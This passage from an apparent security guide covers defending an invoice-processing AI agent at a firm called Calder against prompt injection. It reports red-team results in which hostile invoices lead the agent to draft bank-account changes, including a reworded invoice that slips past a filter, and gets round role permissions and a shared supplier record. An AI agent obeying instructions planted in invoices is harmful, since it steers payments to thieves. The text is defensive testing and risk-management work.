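The testers try the filter in the original copy, with direct changes still allowed, so that they can compare the results with the first exercise. They replay the 200 hostile invoices, and the number of successes falls from six (3%) to one (0.5%). They then spend half a day rewording their best invoice, and it passes the filter and works in 29 of 40 attempts. The filter also lets through the forged invoices that contain no instructions, so the agent drafts as many changes from them as before. A manager who saw only the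 replay results might well buy the filter without knowing about either weakness.

About one supplier in ten changes banks each year, which makes 90 genuine changes.

| | Filter | Agent may not draft bank changes |
|---|---|---|
| Successes in the 200 original attempts | 1 | 0 |
| Successes with the reworded invoice | 29 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Drafts from 20 forged invoices without instructions | 18 | 0 |
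| Extra work each year | Check 240 genuine invoices blocked by mistake, at 5 minutes each; retune and retest for 8 hours every quarter | Clerk A types 90 changes, at 4 extra minutes each |
| Extra staff time each year | 52 hours | 6 hours |

The rule is better for both security and staff time, because changes of bank account are much rarer than invoices. It also fails more safely. The agent now only puts a notice in clerk A's queue, and if a hostile invoice stops it from doing so, Calder pays the account already on file.

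Under this rule, clerk A could still be deceived into typing in the thief's account number herself, so Calder adds a second check. The ERP system will not pay a new account until another employee has phoned the supplier, on a number that has been on file for at least 90 days, and recorded the call. At 15 minutes each, 90 calls take 22.5 hours a year, so the two measures together take 28.5 hours. Calder also removes the agent's permission to change phone numbers, because a thief could otherwise use the agent to plant a false number and wait 90 days.

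The retest takes four days. When the testers first call the tool directly with the agent's account, the ERP system still accepts a draft, because a second role grants the permission that the administrator removed from the first. He removes it from the second role too, and the ERP system rejects the next calls. The testers then send the invoice that worked in the original attack another 40 times. No supplier record changes, but in two runs the agent proposes a payment through the shared record for one-off suppliers, which takes the account number from the invoice. Calder blocks the agent from using that record, and the attack fails in all 40 further runs.

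The testers also run ordinary invoices, including ten genuine changes of bank, to make sure the fix hasn't stopped normal work. Finally, they send 20 new forged invoices, this time with someone ready to answer emails and phone calls. One gets through because the phone number on file is disconnected, so the employee calls the number on the invoice and a tester answers. Calder now requires the finance manager's approval whenever the number on file does not work.

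### Who has to fix it

Calder could repair this flaw because it controlled the agent's role. Often, though, the vendor and the customer each think the other should act, as with the ServiceNow agents that could recruit one another. AppOmni reports that its attack worked even with ServiceNow's prompt injection protection switched on, but ServiceNow considered the behaviour intended. In TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider*, AppOmni's researcher agreed that the behaviour was not a bug in the AI, but blamed default settings that are easy to overlook.

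Calling a flaw a configuration issue is fair if a safer setting exists, the vendor's documents explain the danger, and the product still does its job with that setting on. Even then, the vendor chose the default and knows far better than a new customer what it allows, so it should ship the safer setting and let customers relax it.

The label can affect when a flaw gets fixed. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026) records ShareLeak and PipeLeak as a single incident. ShareLeak has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10, according to Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026), but a company that sets repair deadlines by catalogue score would have had no deadline for PipeLeak. Calder sets its deadlines by what the testers achieved, so a flaw that let them redirect a payment has to be fixed before the next payment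 run, whoever is at fault.

Oracle says prompt injection is outside NetSuite's control, which is true of the cause. The customer chooses the outside agent and its model, and Oracle can't make that model ignore malicious instructions in an invoice. But NetSuite can limit the consequences, because it controls what a tool may do once the agent calls it. Oracle already restricts what the tools can do, and it advises customers to create separate roles for different tools. If a customer needs a narrower permission than NetSuite offers, such as one to edit a supplier's address but not its bank account, only Oracle or whoever wrote the tool can supply it.

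The customer bears the loss while a dispute continues. It can switch off the tool, ask the vendor for a written answer and attach that answer to its record of the remaining risk.

### When to test again

A result applies to the system that the testers attacked, and several kinds of change can make it out of date.

| Event | What may have changed | Smallest useful retest |
|---|---|---|
| New model version, or a substitute chosen by the provider | The response to the same invoice | The best hostile invoices, 40 runs each, and the ordinary invoices |
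| New tool or changed description | What a misled model can do, or the text it reads | Redraw the map, then attack through the tool's output |
| New or changed role | Which requests the ERP system accepts | Direct calls to every forbidden action |
| New ERP release | Forms, defaults and checks | The same direct calls, plus invoices that break each rule |
| New data source | Who can write to the model | Hostile text through the new source |

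The retests for roles and ERP releases take only minutes, but they are easy to skip. SAP's Python library lost a security check in one release and regained it in a later one, so even a routine update is worth retesting. Calder requires the retest before closing any such change. It also records the model version named in every reply so that it notices when the provider switches models.

Test results also become outdated when nothing at Calder changes. In the experiments by Kurakin and colleagues, Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted the attacks in 76% of scenarios when an older model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, wrote them, but in only 34% when Gemini 4 Argon did, with 150 attempts in both cases. Calder therefore retests every six months with the strongest attacking model its testers can use, and asks them to write new hostile invoices instead of reusing the old ones.

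### Signing for what remains

After the retest, some risk is left that Calder could reduce only by spending more or by giving up the agent. Somebody with the authority to do either should accept that risk in writing. At Calder this is the managing director, who signs the following statement:

> A forged invoice could still lead us to pay a thief. In the December retest, 1 of 20 forged invoices reached the payment file because an employee phoned the number printed on the invoice. We now require the finance manager's approval in such cases, but nobody has tested that step. We could lose up to €120,000, the most we owe any one supplier in a month. We rely on the ERP rule that stops the agent from changing bank details and on calls to suppliers. The ERP administrator maintains the rule, and the accounts-payable supervisor is responsible for the calls. We have not tested the model provider's security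 and have only the provider's word for it. If a payment goes to the wrong recipient, the supervisor calls the bank at once and the administrator disables the agent's account. Our acceptance of this risk ends on 30 June 2027, or earlier if the model, a tool, a role, the ERP release or a data source changes and the retest fails.

The statement gives the test result together with its conditions, because a later reader could not tell from "low risk" what the testers had measured. It also identifies the untested step, which a manager might otherwise have counted as a fix. The loss is in euros so that the director can compare it with the company's cash and insurance. The end date matters because people forget acceptances, and a risk accepted as a temporary measure can easily remain after the person who signed for it has left.

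The security employee should not sign, because she can't decide to spend €120,000 or to withdraw the agent. Nor should the manager who bought the agent, because he or she has the wrong incentive. If the director won't sign, the agent loses access to that tool until someone reduces the risk to a level he will accept.
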